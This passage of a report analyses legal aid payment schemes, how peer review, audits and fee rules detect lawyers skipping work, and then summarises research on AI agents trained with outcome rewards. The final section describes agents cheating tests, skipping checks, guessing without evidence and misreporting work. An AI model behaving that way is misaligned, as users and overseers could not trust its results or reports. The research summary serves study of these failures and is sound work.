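Advisers filled in one form when they opened a case and another when they closed it. They recorded the time spent, the seniority of the staff and the result, chosen from 13 options such as a lump sum for the client or a creditor held off. The researchers analysed 82,705 closed cases. The Board was already interested in judging firms by results. *Developing outcome measures for the assessment of quality and competence of firms* reviews eight papers on the idea that the Board received in 1996 and 1997.

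The second measure was peer review, in which experienced practitioners grade a sample of case files against written criteria. The researchers chose seven reviewers from 170 applicants. All seven were solicitors with experience of both private practice and the non-profit sector. They gave each file a mark from 1 to 5:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Non-performance |
| 2 | Inadequate professional services |
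| 3 | Threshold competence |
| 4 | Competence plus |
| 5 | Excellence |

The researchers drew 30 closed files at random for each selected supplier, and the published results cover 718 files. A second reviewer marked about a quarter of the files again to check consistency. Reviewers considered whether the advice was legally correct, how well the adviser had gathered facts, and whether any further fact-finding was appropriate. They also assessed directly whether the work fell short on thoroughness. If the adviser had done nothing more after the initial interview and advice, the reviewer had to decide whether that was acceptable.

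In *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance*, Sherr and Paterson explain why they came to prefer files to other evidence. Hearings are often postponed, so an observer may have nothing to watch, and sitting in on a client interview is intrusive. Files are cheaper to review and usually contain enough to support a judgement, but they contain only what the adviser wrote down. If a client mentions one debt and the adviser never asks about others, the reviewer may notice the missing question but can't know whether there were other debts.

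The third measure partly filled this gap. Four people recruited from acting and market research posed as clients with a problem that the researchers had written, so the researchers knew the facts whether or not the adviser asked about them. The researchers selected 45 suppliers (33 solicitors and 12 agencies), which had all agreed to such visits in their contracts but did not know when one would happen. The four reported how staff had treated them and what advice they had received, and the peer reviewers judged the advice. The visits excluded welfare benefits and immigration, because an adviser might have phoned a government office and discovered that the client did not exist.

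Finally, the researchers posted questionnaires to 3,052 real clients and received 867 usable replies (28%). The questions covered things a client could reasonably judge, such as whether the adviser listened, had enough time and explained what would happen.

### Cost and quality in the randomised groups

Among the solicitors, the no-target firms did the best work, followed by the hourly firms and then the target firms. The no-target firms also cost slightly more per case than the others. Moorhead and colleagues describe the cost differences between the three groups as marginal compared with the gap of about £100 a case between solicitors and agencies. They say the quality differences between the groups were also smaller than those between solicitors and agencies, but their article doesn't give each group's quality scores.

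Others described the result more strongly. Emmerson's *Bright future for civil aid* (Law Society Gazette, 2001) calls the arrangement closest to price tendering "by far the least successful". Emmerson chaired an association of legal aid lawyers, who had good reason to dislike price tendering. Rohan's *Report reveals flaws in legal aid advice* also identifies the target firms as the worst performers. Both describe the same full report, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

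Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory fits this ranking better than Lee's model does. Lee's model wrongly predicts that both fixed-sum groups would do worse than the hourly firms, because extra effort on a case earned them nothing. The target firms had to deliver a measured number of cases, and the easiest way to find time for another case was to do less on the existing ones. The no-target firms, whose contract was closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, could stop taking cases and finish the ones they had.

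The Board also limited the time hourly firms could spend on each case, so hourly pay without such limits might have produced better work.

Doing better work on fewer cases may have left some people without any help. The no-target firms had a higher cost per case, which suggests that they did more on each case or helped fewer people for the same money. None of the four measures covered people who never became clients, apart from the few actors firms turned away. A payer choosing between a case target and an open budget would need to know how many people missed out.

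Random assignment makes the ranking more credible than a before-and-after comparison would, but there were only about 33 firms in each group, and the peer review covered far fewer. If reviewers marked 30 files per firm, the 718 files would have come from about 24 firms. That is roughly six per group, since the researchers aimed to represent the groups equally, so one or two poor firms could have put a group in last place. Files from the same firm also tend to resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation in marks came from differences between firms, 180 files from six firms would be about as informative as 46 files from 46 firms.

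The published statistics do not establish the ranking either. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of a mark below threshold competence were 6.4 times as high for the no-target firms as for the agencies, 5.1 times as high for the hourly firms and 4.7 times as high for the target firms. That would make the no-target firms, supposedly the best group, the worst. But these estimates are very imprecise. The reported significance level implies that the true figure for the no-target firms could plausibly have been anything from about 1.4 to 29.

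The adjustment may also have hidden the effect of payment. It allowed for the time spent on each case and the adviser's seniority, two of the main ways a payment method can affect quality. The Legal Services Commission's *Focus 35* (2001) names time spent and the adviser's experience as key predictors of quality in the trial. If the no-target firms did better work because they spent longer on it, comparing cases that took equal time would remove their advantage.

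Firms may also have left the trial after learning how they would be paid. The Board had expected about 120 firms and the study covered 100, but Moorhead and colleagues' article does not discuss whether any withdrew. If busy firms left the target group because they disliked the target, the groups would no longer be comparable.

Every firm also knew that researchers would be reading its files and sending actors. The Board had promised that performance in the trial would not affect future contracts, but some firms may still have wanted to impress it. Unobserved firms on the same contract might have cut more work, in which case the differences measured in the trial were too small. The trial is moderate evidence that adding a case target to a fixed sum lowers quality, but it does not reliably show by how much.

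### Solicitors and non-profit agencies

The agencies differed from the solicitors in much more than how they were paid. Most of their advisers were not lawyers, and the agencies were non-profit and tended to specialise in this work, while many solicitors treated it as a sideline. Comparing the two groups therefore can't isolate the effect of payment, even though the comparison showed larger differences.

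Agencies usually spent at least two and a half hours longer than solicitors on a comparable case. Their hourly rate was about £5 lower, but each case cost about twice as much. Their contracts required each caseworker to complete 1,100 hours a year, and the easiest way to do so was to spend longer on each case. Agencies could also count some non-legal work towards the total. Most solicitors had better-paid work waiting, which gave them an incentive to spend less time on each case.

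Some of the agencies' extra time reflected a broader view of the job. When a client had a court summons for one debt, a solicitor would usually advise on that debt, while an agency might review everything the client owed and negotiate with several creditors. Rescheduling made up 89% of the agencies' debt cases and 52% of the solicitors'. Challenges to whether the client owed the money made up only 4% of the agencies' debt cases, compared with 31% of the solicitors'. In taking the broader approach, the agencies may have missed some debts that clients could have disputed.

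The main results for the two sectors were:

| Measure | Solicitors | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who rated the service excellent or very good | 70% | 76% |
| Files above threshold competence | 24% | 41% |
| Files below threshold competence | 25% | 25% |
| Cases with the most common of four concrete results | 4% | 13% |
| Planned actor visits with access problems | 5 of 33 | 5 of 12 |

The agencies did more very good work, but the two sectors had the same share of inadequate work before the researchers adjusted for other factors. The fivefold difference in the odds of a low mark appeared only after that adjustment, so it depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right. The agencies' lead in very good work is more convincing because it appears in the unadjusted marks. The reviewers knew which files came from agencies, but they were all solicitors themselves, so any professional loyalty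 would have reduced the agencies' lead.

The researchers still found better work at the agencies after adjusting for time, so longer hours don't seem to explain the whole difference. They think specialisation mattered more than whether the adviser was a lawyer. Paying for required hours clearly produced more hours, but some may have done little for the client. It is therefore not a proven way to get better work.

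### What each measure could detect

Clients rated agencies significantly higher than solicitors on eight of ten detailed questions, including whether the adviser had enough time for them, but the difference in overall ratings fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment. Only 13% of the solicitors' clients rated the service poor or very poor, although reviewers found that 25% of the solicitors' files fell below threshold competence. The two samples covered different cases, so the gap is only a rough guide to what clients missed, but it fits the Scottish evidence that clients can judge little about the quality of legal work.

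The solicitors and agencies differed more clearly in their results, but most cases had none of the four concrete results that the researchers compared: a lump sum, a new or higher regular payment, property kept or recovered, and action by someone else prevented. Together, these account for about 10% of the solicitors' cases and no more than about 40% of the agencies'. A client who learns that a landlord is within his rights may have received excellent advice without getting any of these results.

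The type of case also affected the results. Challenges to a decision made up 56% of the agencies' welfare benefits cases and 28% of the solicitors', and a successful challenge often brings the client money. After adjusting for case type and other differences, the researchers estimated that a solicitor was about a quarter as likely as an agency to get a financial gain for the client in a benefits case, and about half as likely in an employment case. The results in housing were mixed.

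Peer review could detect poor work in cases with no result to count. Neither the clients' ratings nor the coded results could have shown that an adviser had stopped too soon. According to Rohan, reviewers criticised an inappropriate lack of work after the first interview in 40% of cases. That figure seems high, since 25% of files fell below threshold competence and Rohan puts the overall share of substandard cases at 19%. Perhaps the 40% refers only to files where the adviser had done nothing further, because the reviewers' question applied only to those files.

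The actors' visits raised more concerns about the advice at agencies than at solicitors' firms, although the difference was not statistically significant. Volunteers often handled the first interview at an agency, whereas the reviewed files mostly contained the work of paid specialists. All 12 agencies eventually saw the actor, but five did so only after persistence that many real clients would not have shown. Five of the 33 solicitors' firms turned the actor away. A payer who relied only on files would have missed the volunteers' advice and the people who gave up before being seen.

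The actors' visits tested only the first interview, so they couldn't show whether an adviser would later have checked the client's story. Only about 11 visits were planned for each of the three payment groups, too few to compare them. Peer review was the most useful of the four measures for finding missing work. The Research Excellence Framework's *Monitoring quality to raise standards of legal practice* records that the Legal Services Commission, the Board's successor, began a rolling programme of peer review in 2003.

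### Limits for criminal cases and fixed fees

The firms had volunteered and tended to be larger and more committed to legal aid than most. The peer review then focused on busy suppliers in towns, which the researchers thought were probably among the better ones. Less committed firms might have responded more strongly to a fixed sum, as Lee's model predicts for lawyers who give little weight to their clients' interests.

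The trial also had no equivalent of a guilty plea, which a client usually can't undo after conviction. Someone with a debt problem can go back for more help or try another adviser.

The good result for no-target firms gives little reassurance about California's yearly contracts. No-target firms could limit how many cases they took, but lawyers on those contracts may be unable to. A lawyer who can't has a fixed income, like a no-target firm, but could have an even heavier caseload than a target firm.

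The trial did not test a fixed fee per case either. *Review of quality issues in legal advice* (Trude and Gibbs, 2010) dates the introduction of fixed fees in civil legal aid to October 2007, eight years after the trial ended. The review covers asylum work, where a separate pilot in Solihull paid lawyers by the hour for early and thorough preparation. Firms that charged more than the average for that pilot won 44% of their cases at the first decision, compared with 31% for firms that charged less. Asylum advice organisations commissioned the review and had an interest in higher fees. The pilot did not randomly assign firms to spend more or less time, so the higher-charging firms may have won more often because they had better lawyers or stronger cases.

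## Quality measures and audits used in legal aid

In the English trial, experienced reviewers found missing work by reading closed files. That helps later clients only if lawyers then become more thorough, or if the payer stops using those who don't. Legal aid payers have tried inspections, caseload limits and changes to the fee. Much of what they publish describes procedures, so it is often unclear whether a safeguard reduced skipped work or only detected some of it.

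### File checklists

In the 1990s the Legal Aid Board approved firms in England and Wales partly by checking their files against lists called transaction criteria. *Developing outcome measures for the assessment of quality and competence* explains that each area of law had its own list of the basic information a competent lawyer would have on file. Every file was supposed to contain these items, so auditors could judge a firm from a sample of its files.

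A checklist for criminal cases might include whether the lawyer recorded the names of possible witnesses. An auditor can check this without legal judgement, and a lawyer who never asks about witnesses will fail. But a lawyer who writes down the names and never calls anyone will pass. Checklists can catch lawyers who don't ask basic questions, but they are poor at catching those who don't follow up the answers. They may also lead lawyers to write more down without doing more for the client.

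### Why the Board could not judge firms by results

The Board also considered judging firms by how their cases turned out. Researchers who studied the idea in 1996 and 1997 looked at four measures: the time a case took, its cost, its result and the client's satisfaction.

Most firms had too few similar cases for the Board to compare their results. If one firm won 12 of 20 similar cases and another won 8 of 20, the gap could easily be chance, since two equally good firms would differ by at least that much about one time in four. If the firms' long-run win rates were 60% and 40%, the Board would need about a hundred cases from each to detect the difference reliably. The researchers thought it might be possible to compare four or five firms across the country in some areas of work, but regional differences would make even that unreliable.

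The case categories were also unreliable. Lawyers classified a case when it began and rarely corrected the category as the case changed, and different staff classified similar cases differently. In criminal work, the Board paid the magistrates' court bills and the Crown Court handled its own, and nobody could link a defendant's bills from the two courts.

The same result can also be good for one client and bad for another. Delay usually harms a client who is waiting for money, but it may help one who faces deportation or a trial. Some benefits don't appear in the client's result, for example when a landlord loses a test case over one home and then repairs many others.

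The researchers preferred to wait for the contracting trial's new coding system while the Board gradually improved its other data. Most cases in the trial turned out to have no concrete result to count.

Case outcomes are more useful for judging a payment scheme than for judging a firm. Lee could detect harm in North Carolina because the study combined 165,526 cases. Few lawyers there would have had enough similar cases to show whether they had contributed to that harm.

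### Routine peer review

The Legal Aid Agency, which now runs legal aid in England and Wales, uses peer review to check the quality of firms' work. Reviewers have completed more than 6,600 reviews since 2005, according to the Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026). Each firm has a review every three to five years, unless the Agency wants to check it sooner.

A computer program picks 15 closed files at random, and an experienced lawyer in the same field reads 12 of them. The other three are spares. Including the written report, the review takes up to 14 hours, or a little over an hour per file. The reviewer considers what the firm found out from the client and other sources, what it advised, and what it did next. The firm then gets a grade from 1 (excellence) to 5 (failure in performance), the reverse of the scale in the trial. The grade is not an average, and good work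 on some files does not necessarily make up for poor work on others.

Reviewers don't know why the Agency chose a firm. The Agency chooses some firms that are under suspicion and some that are not, so reviewers have a range of work to compare and are less likely to expect the worst.

A grade of 4 or 5 breaches the firm's contract, and the firm has to pay for the review. After about six months, a different reviewer normally reads files that the firm opened and closed after the first grade became final. A firm that fails a second time can lose its contract. The Agency also publishes the grades.

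Government statisticians concluded that 12 files give at least 97.5% confidence that the grade reflects the firm's overall quality. But a firm can do decent work overall and still skip essential checks in some cases. The table shows how often 12 random files would include none of those cases:

| Share of the firm's files with a serious shortfall | Chance that the 12 files include none |
|---|---|
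| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 40% | 0.2% |

Even when the sample includes such a file, the file may not reveal the shortfall.

The Agency's sampling rules may also miss some of the files where skipped work is most likely. In criminal law, a reviewer usually reads three Crown Court cases, two that ended at the police station, four with not guilty pleas and three that earned a non-standard fee, which are mostly heavier cases. A quick guilty plea in a magistrates' court for the ordinary fixed fee fits none of these groups. In family law, normally no more than five of the sampled files may involve less than two hours' work. Longer files give the reviewer more to assess, but a very short file may be short because the lawyer skipped something. But the Agency adjusts the sample to each firm's mix of work, so some quick pleas may still be included.

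If a firm closes 200 cases a year and has a review every four years, reviewers will read 1.5% of its files. That could still deter skipped work, because the firm can lose its whole contract.

The process document gives no figures on how many firms fail or how many improve by their second review. Those figures would help, but the improvement rate could make peer review look more effective than it is, since a firm that failed partly because of an unlucky sample of files would tend to do better the second time without changing anything. A better test would be to review some randomly chosen firms early and compare their later files with those of firms still waiting for a review.

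Scotland leaves peer review of civil legal aid to the profession. The Law Society of Scotland's *Annual Report on the Civil Legal Aid Quality Assurance Scheme* (2025) says the Society has been responsible for quality since 2003 and that every firm registered for this work is subject to review. In England, the Legal Aid Agency updated its criteria in 2026 for all five areas of law it reviews (*Updated peer review quality guides and criteria sheets*). Clearer criteria may make grades more consistent.

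### What cost audits look for

Cost auditors check whether a firm has claimed the right amount. The Legal Aid Agency may audit a firm because its claims look unusual, a contract manager asks, or some time has passed since the last audit. It can recover money and end the contract if problems continue, according to the Legal Aid Agency's *List of LAA Audit and Assurance Activities* (2025). These powers mainly protect the Agency from overcharging, but the bigger danger under a fixed fee is that the lawyer does too little work.

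Contracts for immigration and asylum work include a rule against doing too little. A firm's total fixed fees cannot exceed what it would have earned for the same work at hourly rates by more than 20% (Summers, 2026, *How Immigration Legal Aid is Paid*). The fee for the early stages of an asylum case is £559, so a firm that did only this work would have to record an average of about £466 of work per case at hourly rates.

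The rule applies to the average, so a firm could record £300 of work in six cases and £720 in the other four and still comply, without anyone checking whether the six clients needed more. The Agency normally checks only a sample of at least 20 fixed-fee claims, and it pays the full fee unless it rejects a claim altogether, so a firm that rounds up its hours runs little risk. Summers works for Public Law Project, a charity that has long criticised fixed fees. The analysis covers what the contract rewards, so it identifies weaknesses in the terms but doesn't show how many firms exploit them.

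Officials have also found it hard to detect skipped work in billing data. For the Ministry of Justice's *Study of Legal Advice at Local Level* (2009), officials visited advisers around England and Wales two years after fixed fees were introduced in most civil legal aid. Some advisers said that they or others were picking easy cases or giving work to inexperienced staff. The officials found little hard data to confirm or refute this. A fall in the average time per case, for example, could mean that advisers had become more efficient or that they were choosing easier cases.

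The number of new cases had risen by 1.84%, which the body running legal aid took as a sign that advisers were adapting well. But many advisers said they were opening more cases for each client, much as some Scottish solicitors seem to have done after 1999. The officials recommended considering a system to monitor how the fees affected clients.

More auditing could also drive firms away. In a survey for the Ministry of Justice's *Review of Civil Legal Aid* (2025), 49% of legal aid firms and agencies said the administration involved in getting paid was likely to stop them from continuing the work. They usually can't charge for the time it takes. If careful firms leave because of paperwork, auditing could lower quality even while catching some poor work.

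### Asylum files under fixed fees

Asylum cases need careful preparation because a decision may depend on whether officials believe the client's account, so refugee organisations followed fixed fees closely. Gibbs's *Justice at Risk* (2010) combined interviews with an early analysis of case files and concluded that the payment system discouraged good work. A later report from the project, the Baring Foundation's *Justice at Risk* (2014), concluded that fixed fees reward those who spend less time. The organisations behind the research provided legal help to asylum seekers and had an interest in higher fees. A file review can show that some work was poor, but it can't show that the fee was the cause unless there are comparable files from lawyers paid another way.

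Jo Wilding, a barrister, studied the whole market for immigration and asylum legal aid. In The Justice Gap, she reports that solicitors told her an asylum case cost them twice the fixed fee on average. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Jo Wilding launches Droughts and Deserts*, she found that good firms limited their legal aid work so that their other work could cover the losses. The Legal Action Group adds that some preferred complex cases that paid by the hour.

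Her findings suggest that fixed fees can also harm clients by changing which firms do the work. If careful firms lose money on each case and take fewer, while less careful firms don't, the average quality of work falls even if no firm changes how it works. Experienced lawyers left the appointment list in Macon County, North Carolina, for similar reasons. Wilding recommended raising the minimum peer review grade and the fees together. A higher standard on the same fee would require more unpaid work and might drive out more firms.

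Peer review can't protect people whom firms turn away because, as Summers points out, reviewers only see files from cases the firm accepted. When the government planned the 2007 fixed fees, it said that peer review would guard against firms choosing simple cases.

A file can also look better than the work behind it. Summers describes an asylum seeker, called Samir in the report, who said his solicitor rushed their meetings and made mistakes in his statement. Samir tried to correct the mistakes, but he said the solicitor submitted his own version. The Home Office refused the claim. A reviewer would have found a completed statement in the file and might not have known that Samir disputed it.

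### Letting heavy cases leave the fixed fee

An exceptional-case clause deals with the cases in which a fixed fee pays a careful lawyer least. In English immigration and asylum work, a case moves to hourly pay once the work is worth more than twice the fee. For the early stages of an asylum case, the payments look like this:

| Value of the work at hourly rates | Payment |
|---|---|
| £300 | £559 |
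| £559 | £559 |
| £1,100 | £559 |
| £1,150 | £1,150 |

A lawyer who has done £559 of work earns nothing more by doubling it, but one who has done £1,100 of work can earn almost £600 more by doing another £50. The clause therefore encourages extra work only when lawyers are near or past the threshold, and some of that work may be unnecessary. Until April 2023 the threshold was three times the fee, so a wider range of cases included unpaid work.

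Raising the fixed fee also raises the threshold for hourly pay. A case with £1,100 of work would qualify for hourly pay under a £500 fee but not under a £600 fee, so the lawyer would earn £500 less after the increase. The Immigration Law Practitioners' Association opposed a fee increase in 2020 for this reason.

The Agency checks every claim for hourly pay under the clause and can reduce it. If it cuts a firm's claims by more than 10% in total over the assessment period, the firm has breached its contract. The lawyers who record the most work on a case therefore face the closest checks. In 2024–25, only 4.5% of asylum claims and 20.2% of immigration claims moved to hourly pay. Summers thinks the extra risk partly explains why so few did.

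In Scotland, officials had granted only 28 of 158 applications for exceptional status by 2004. Tata and Stephen's figures imply that firms took about 69,000 summary legal aid cases in 2001–02 alone, so exceptional status can have affected very few cases. Exceptions were much more common in North Carolina, where about 10% of pilot cases moved to hourly pay.

Guilty pleas and jail terms still rose in North Carolina, so the clause did not solve the problem, though it may have prevented some harm. A lawyer who takes a plea at the first meeting may never learn that the case was heavy enough to qualify.

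Summers suggests that the Agency could pay by the hour and check only a sample of claims from firms with a good record. Alternatively, it could make each fixed fee cover less work, so that cases under the same fee differ less. Immigration lawyers already receive another advocacy fee for each extra day of a tribunal hearing, which gives them less reason to prefer short hearings. But Summers accepts that a long list of small fees might be harder to administer than hourly pay.

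### Rewarding lawyers with future cases

Payers can also give more cases to lawyers who do good work. As Schwall's model showed, this helps only if the people awarding the cases can recognise good work and want to reward it. In Harris County, Texas, judges seem to have rewarded campaign donations instead. *Pay to Play*, an early draft by Sukhatme and Jenkins, linked donations to 329,638 felony cases with court-assigned lawyers from 2005 to 2018.

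Judges gave lawyers who had donated to them more than twice as many cases as they gave other lawyers, although the two groups had similar education and experience. If anything, the donors did worse at getting charges dismissed or keeping clients out of prison. One lawyer missed the same type of filing deadline for two men on death row, and the state executed both. A judge who had received $9,000 from this lawyer appointed him to 2,306 cases between 2004 and 2018.

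Donors might have received more cases for other reasons, such as a close working relationship with the judge. But lawyers with below-average results were getting the most work. Sukhatme and Jenkins suggest that the large caseloads may explain the poor results. Judges who want to get through their cases may also prefer lawyers who close them quickly. If so, the prospect of future work would strengthen the incentive a fixed fee gives lawyers to skip checks.

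Peer review in England gives lawyers a better incentive, because the reviewer who grades their work has read the files and gains nothing from a quick plea.

### Caseload limits

Caseload limits are meant to leave lawyers enough time for each client. Rubin (2026) reports in *State's privatized public defense leads to caseloads 3x the basic standards* that the most permissive American standard allows 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours a year. A newer national standard allows only 59 felonies a year, even if all are at the least serious level.

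The Wren Collective's *We Can't Wait* examined contracts from the 24 California counties that rely mainly on flat fees. None set a limit on caseloads. Only seven provided for independent oversight of the lawyers and only four for supervision. In Del Norte County, two of the four contract lawyers had between 245 and 305 felony cases open at once.

A caseload limit would give lawyers more time, but no reason to spend it on legal aid clients. No contract in the 24 counties barred lawyers from taking private clients, and only one limited them, to five private cases at a time. Under most of these contracts, a lawyer whose caseload fell by half could spend the freed time on better-paid private work. The closest evidence in favour of limits comes from the English trial, where firms that could decide how many cases to take seem to have done better work than those with a target.

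California is starting by collecting better information. According to Rubin, a second law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 requires counties to report lawyers' caseloads. The law on contracts, Assembly Bill 690, also requires lawyers from 2028 to list the cases in which they never met the client outside court, if the contract's administrator asks for it. The list would reveal one kind of skipped work that a count of pleas can't, but it would not show how long any meetings lasted.

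### Bans on flat fees

Critics who think these safeguards can't fix the incentive want to abolish flat fees. The State Bar of California called for this in 1990. The California Senate's *AB 690* analysis describes a 2025 version of the bill that would have banned all flat and per-case fees for this work from 2027. County associations opposed it. The Rural County Representatives of California argued in *Bill of the Week Assembly Bill 690* that counties needed flexibility to suit local conditions and that the state gave them no money for the service. The final law limits the ban to the most serious cases.

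The Wren Collective bases its case for a full ban largely on comparisons with public defenders. In one study of homicide cases in Philadelphia, clients of flat-fee lawyers received life sentences at a 62% higher rate than clients of public defenders. In Harris County, contract lawyers used less than a tenth of the investigative resources public defenders used.

These are large differences, but public defenders usually have supervisors, colleagues and investigators as well as a salary. A county that banned flat fees and paid the same isolated lawyers by the hour might see much less improvement. The Wren Collective does not report how results changed in the states that have banned these contracts, which would be better evidence.

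### Paying for results

Sukhatme and Jenkins propose relaxing the ban on contingent fees in criminal defence and paying court-appointed lawyers partly for performance. They think that ending donations to judges would not help poor defendants much by itself, because lawyers would still earn the most by closing cases quickly.

In the 1990s, the Legal Aid Board needed many similar cases to tell whether one firm was better than another. Paying a bonus for results avoids this problem because it doesn't require comparing firms. If a lawyer's extra work raises the chance of a dismissal from 50% to 60%, the lawyer will earn more bonuses over time, even if nobody can tell from the figures who is working harder.

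But the bonus would have to be large. At North Carolina's rate of $55 an hour, two extra hours are worth $110. If those hours raise the chance of a dismissal by ten percentage points, the lawyer comes out ahead only if the bonus is more than $1,100, about six times the $185 fixed fee. More than 80% of the bonus money would go to dismissals that the lawyer would have won without the extra work. Like other contingent fees, the bonus would also discourage lawyers from recommending good plea deals.

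Some evidence from other public services supports paying by results. *Alternate Strategies for Incomplete Public Contracting*, by De Gruyter, Patouna and Carter, compares two contracts for supporting people with housing problems in Kirklees, in northern England. One paid for results and the other for services delivered. The results contract cost £3,236 per person, against £4,856 for the other. Under the results contract, the share who stayed off housing-related benefits was 6.15 percentage points higher, and the share who found work was 6.2 points higher. Differences in earnings and time in work were small and not statistically significant.

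The study counted the cost of running each contract, which many comparisons leave out, as well as the cost of the service. It did not assign people to the two contracts at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. It also compared paying for results with paying for activity, which is closer to hourly pay than to a fixed fee. Its main results were easy to verify from government records of who claims benefits and who has a job, but no record shows whether a defendant who pleaded guilty would have been acquitted after a proper investigation.

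De Gruyter and colleagues also cite a 2025 meta-analysis of performance-based public contracts, which found a small average benefit that was not statistically significant and was weaker in complex human services. Some providers select the clients most likely to succeed and neglect the rest. Where courts assign cases in rotation, lawyers would find it hard to choose their clients, but they could still neglect those with little chance of a dismissal, who may need a lawyer to argue for a shorter sentence.

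## Experiments on AI agents rewarded for outcomes

AI developers can train two copies of a model on the same tasks with different rewards, which is close to rerunning 2017 in North Carolina with hourly pay. Researchers have published a few comparisons of this kind and many looser ones. In the most useful one, a model rewarded for correct answers checked its own work about as often as before, but adding a reward for short answers nearly eliminated checking on easy problems. Other experiments suggest that agents also stop checking when guessing earns the reward almost as well.

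### Cheating, omission and misreporting

Suppose a developer rewards an agent for repairing a program so that its tests pass. An agent that makes the tests pass without a real repair is cheating the check. An agent that makes the repair but never looks at the files that depend on the repaired code has skipped work the tests don't cover. If it then tells the user that it looked at those files, it is misreporting.

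The legal studies are almost entirely about skipped work. A Scottish solicitor who stopped interviewing witnesses still met the conditions for the fee. Cheating is easier to study, because researchers can set a task that nobody can complete honestly and count the agents that complete it anyway. But cheating rates are a poor guide to skipped work, because an agent that never cheats could still skip checks that nobody asked for.

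### Right answers from poor reasoning

Early research compared rewards for answers with rewards for steps in school mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) concluded that feedback on final answers produces correct answers with less labeling, but developers who also want sound steps need feedback on the steps or something close to it. It recommended outcome feedback mainly where developers can measure success reliably and completely.

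*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested models that grade solutions. The researchers trained several graders on identical data and changed only whether the training judged whole solutions or individual steps. For each problem, each grader picked the solution it rated best out of 500 attempts. The graders trained on individual steps chose better at every amount of training data. The comparison was clean, but it doesn't show how a reward changes the behaviour of the agent producing the solutions, because the graders only chose between finished ones.

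Later studies looked at models already trained on outcomes. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training makes answers more accurate but does not reliably improve the reasoning, because flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer still earns the full reward. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a small outcome-trained model scored much lower on competition problems when graders required sound reasoning as well as a correct answer.

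In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) compared a small model before and after outcome training on 40 tasks. They cut off its written reasoning at different points and measured how much its answer changed. On 19 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and on 17 tasks this became harder. On tasks where the reasoning did badly on both measures, a copy of the model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better.

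The researchers then added a reward for these two qualities. Both improved, and the answers were as accurate as under the outcome reward alone. The model could have reasoned more clearly without losing accuracy, but the outcome reward did not encourage this. This is good evidence that an outcome reward can leave valuable work undone, although unclear reasoning is not the same as a skipped check. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both qualities reliably improved even under the outcome reward alone.

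Outcome rewards can also strengthen checking. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to judge whether a result is correct and rewarding only that final judgement. Attempts that assess each step accurately are more likely to reach the right judgement, so training favours them. This works when the result depends on the steps and the model can't judge it correctly without thinking them through.

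### When a guess earns the reward

An agent rewarded only for correct answers can skip work when guessing is easy. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained an agent to decide whether solutions to programming-contest problems were correct. It could write and run its own tests before giving a verdict. In one diagnostic run, the reward depended only on whether the verdict was right. The average number of tool uses fell from 4.9 per program to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool use rose from 45% to more than 70%. The agent's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

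About 85% of the training programs were faulty, so an agent that rejected every program would be right 85% of the time without running any tests. A lawyer who advised every client to plead guilty might also be right most of the time, but would give bad advice to the few clients with a good defence.

Unlike a lawyer on a fixed fee, the agent lost its reward when the checker found that it had rejected a correct program. The agent stopped testing because guessing already earned the reward often and it was not yet good at testing. With a more balanced mix of correct and incorrect programs, the same reward might have encouraged more testing.

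In the main training, Deng and colleagues gave the agent a reward of only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program and another 0.75 for producing an input that made the program fail. The agent's success rate at finding such inputs rose from 40.6% before training to 62.7% after. The contrast with the diagnostic run suggests that the reward caused the difference, but the researchers do not describe the two runs as otherwise matched.

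The new reward still gave a full point for correctly accepting a program without evidence, because failing to find a fault doesn't prove that there is none. On the training programs, an agent that accepted everything would average 0.15 points, compared with about 0.04 for one that rejected everything without evidence. It is easier to reward an agent for proving that a fault exists than for showing that it looked carefully and found nothing. A lawyer whose investigation turns up no defence has a similar difficulty in showing that the work was done.

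Agents that search for information can also learn to guess. Search-R1 trains a model to search before answering, with a reward for the final answer. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested a model on questions after deleting the evidence needed to answer them. The model declined to answer 47% of the time before Search-R1 training, but 3% to 14% of the time within 100 training steps, across three runs. When correct answers are rewarded, a guess sometimes earns something, while declining earns nothing. An unsupported answer is closer to misreporting than to omission, since the user may assume that the agent found evidence for it.

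In the same study, changing the search results rather than the reward also led agents to skip work. Search agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of attempts when one page repeated a claim, but in only 20% to 31% when eight pages did. They weighed evidence well once they had it, but the repetition led them to stop searching too soon. Scottish solicitors who relied on the prosecution's summary instead of interviewing witnesses ran a similar risk.

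Agents may be able to earn a reward without looking at the evidence. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) argues that training a model on questions about images can strengthen ways of answering that don't use the image, if these are enough to earn the reward. A developer who wants the model to use the image has to build tasks that it can't solve otherwise.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) compared an outcome reward with a process reward, using the same learning method for both. The agents had to decide when they had gathered enough evidence to answer. A simulator calculated what the evidence so far supported, and the process reward scored each decision to continue or stop. The process reward beat the outcome reward by 18.1% on average. After training with the process reward, the share of attempts in which agents had enough evidence when they answered rose from 8% to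 51% on one benchmark, from 0.4% to 12% on another, and from 36% to 74% on a third.

Those last figures compare the agents with the original model, so they don't show whether the outcome reward made agents gather less evidence. Even before this training, the original model often answered too soon. On turns when it lacked evidence and its own stated beliefs still included several possible answers, it answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the task. A developer who finds an agent skipping checks therefore can't assume that the latest reward caused it.

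### Adding a reward for short answers

In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison most like a change in legal aid fees. They trained one copy of a mathematics model with a reward for correct answers and another with the same reward plus a bonus for brevity. They then counted words such as "wait" and "check", which often mark where a model reconsiders its work. The table covers the easiest and hardest of their five problem sets. Tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write.

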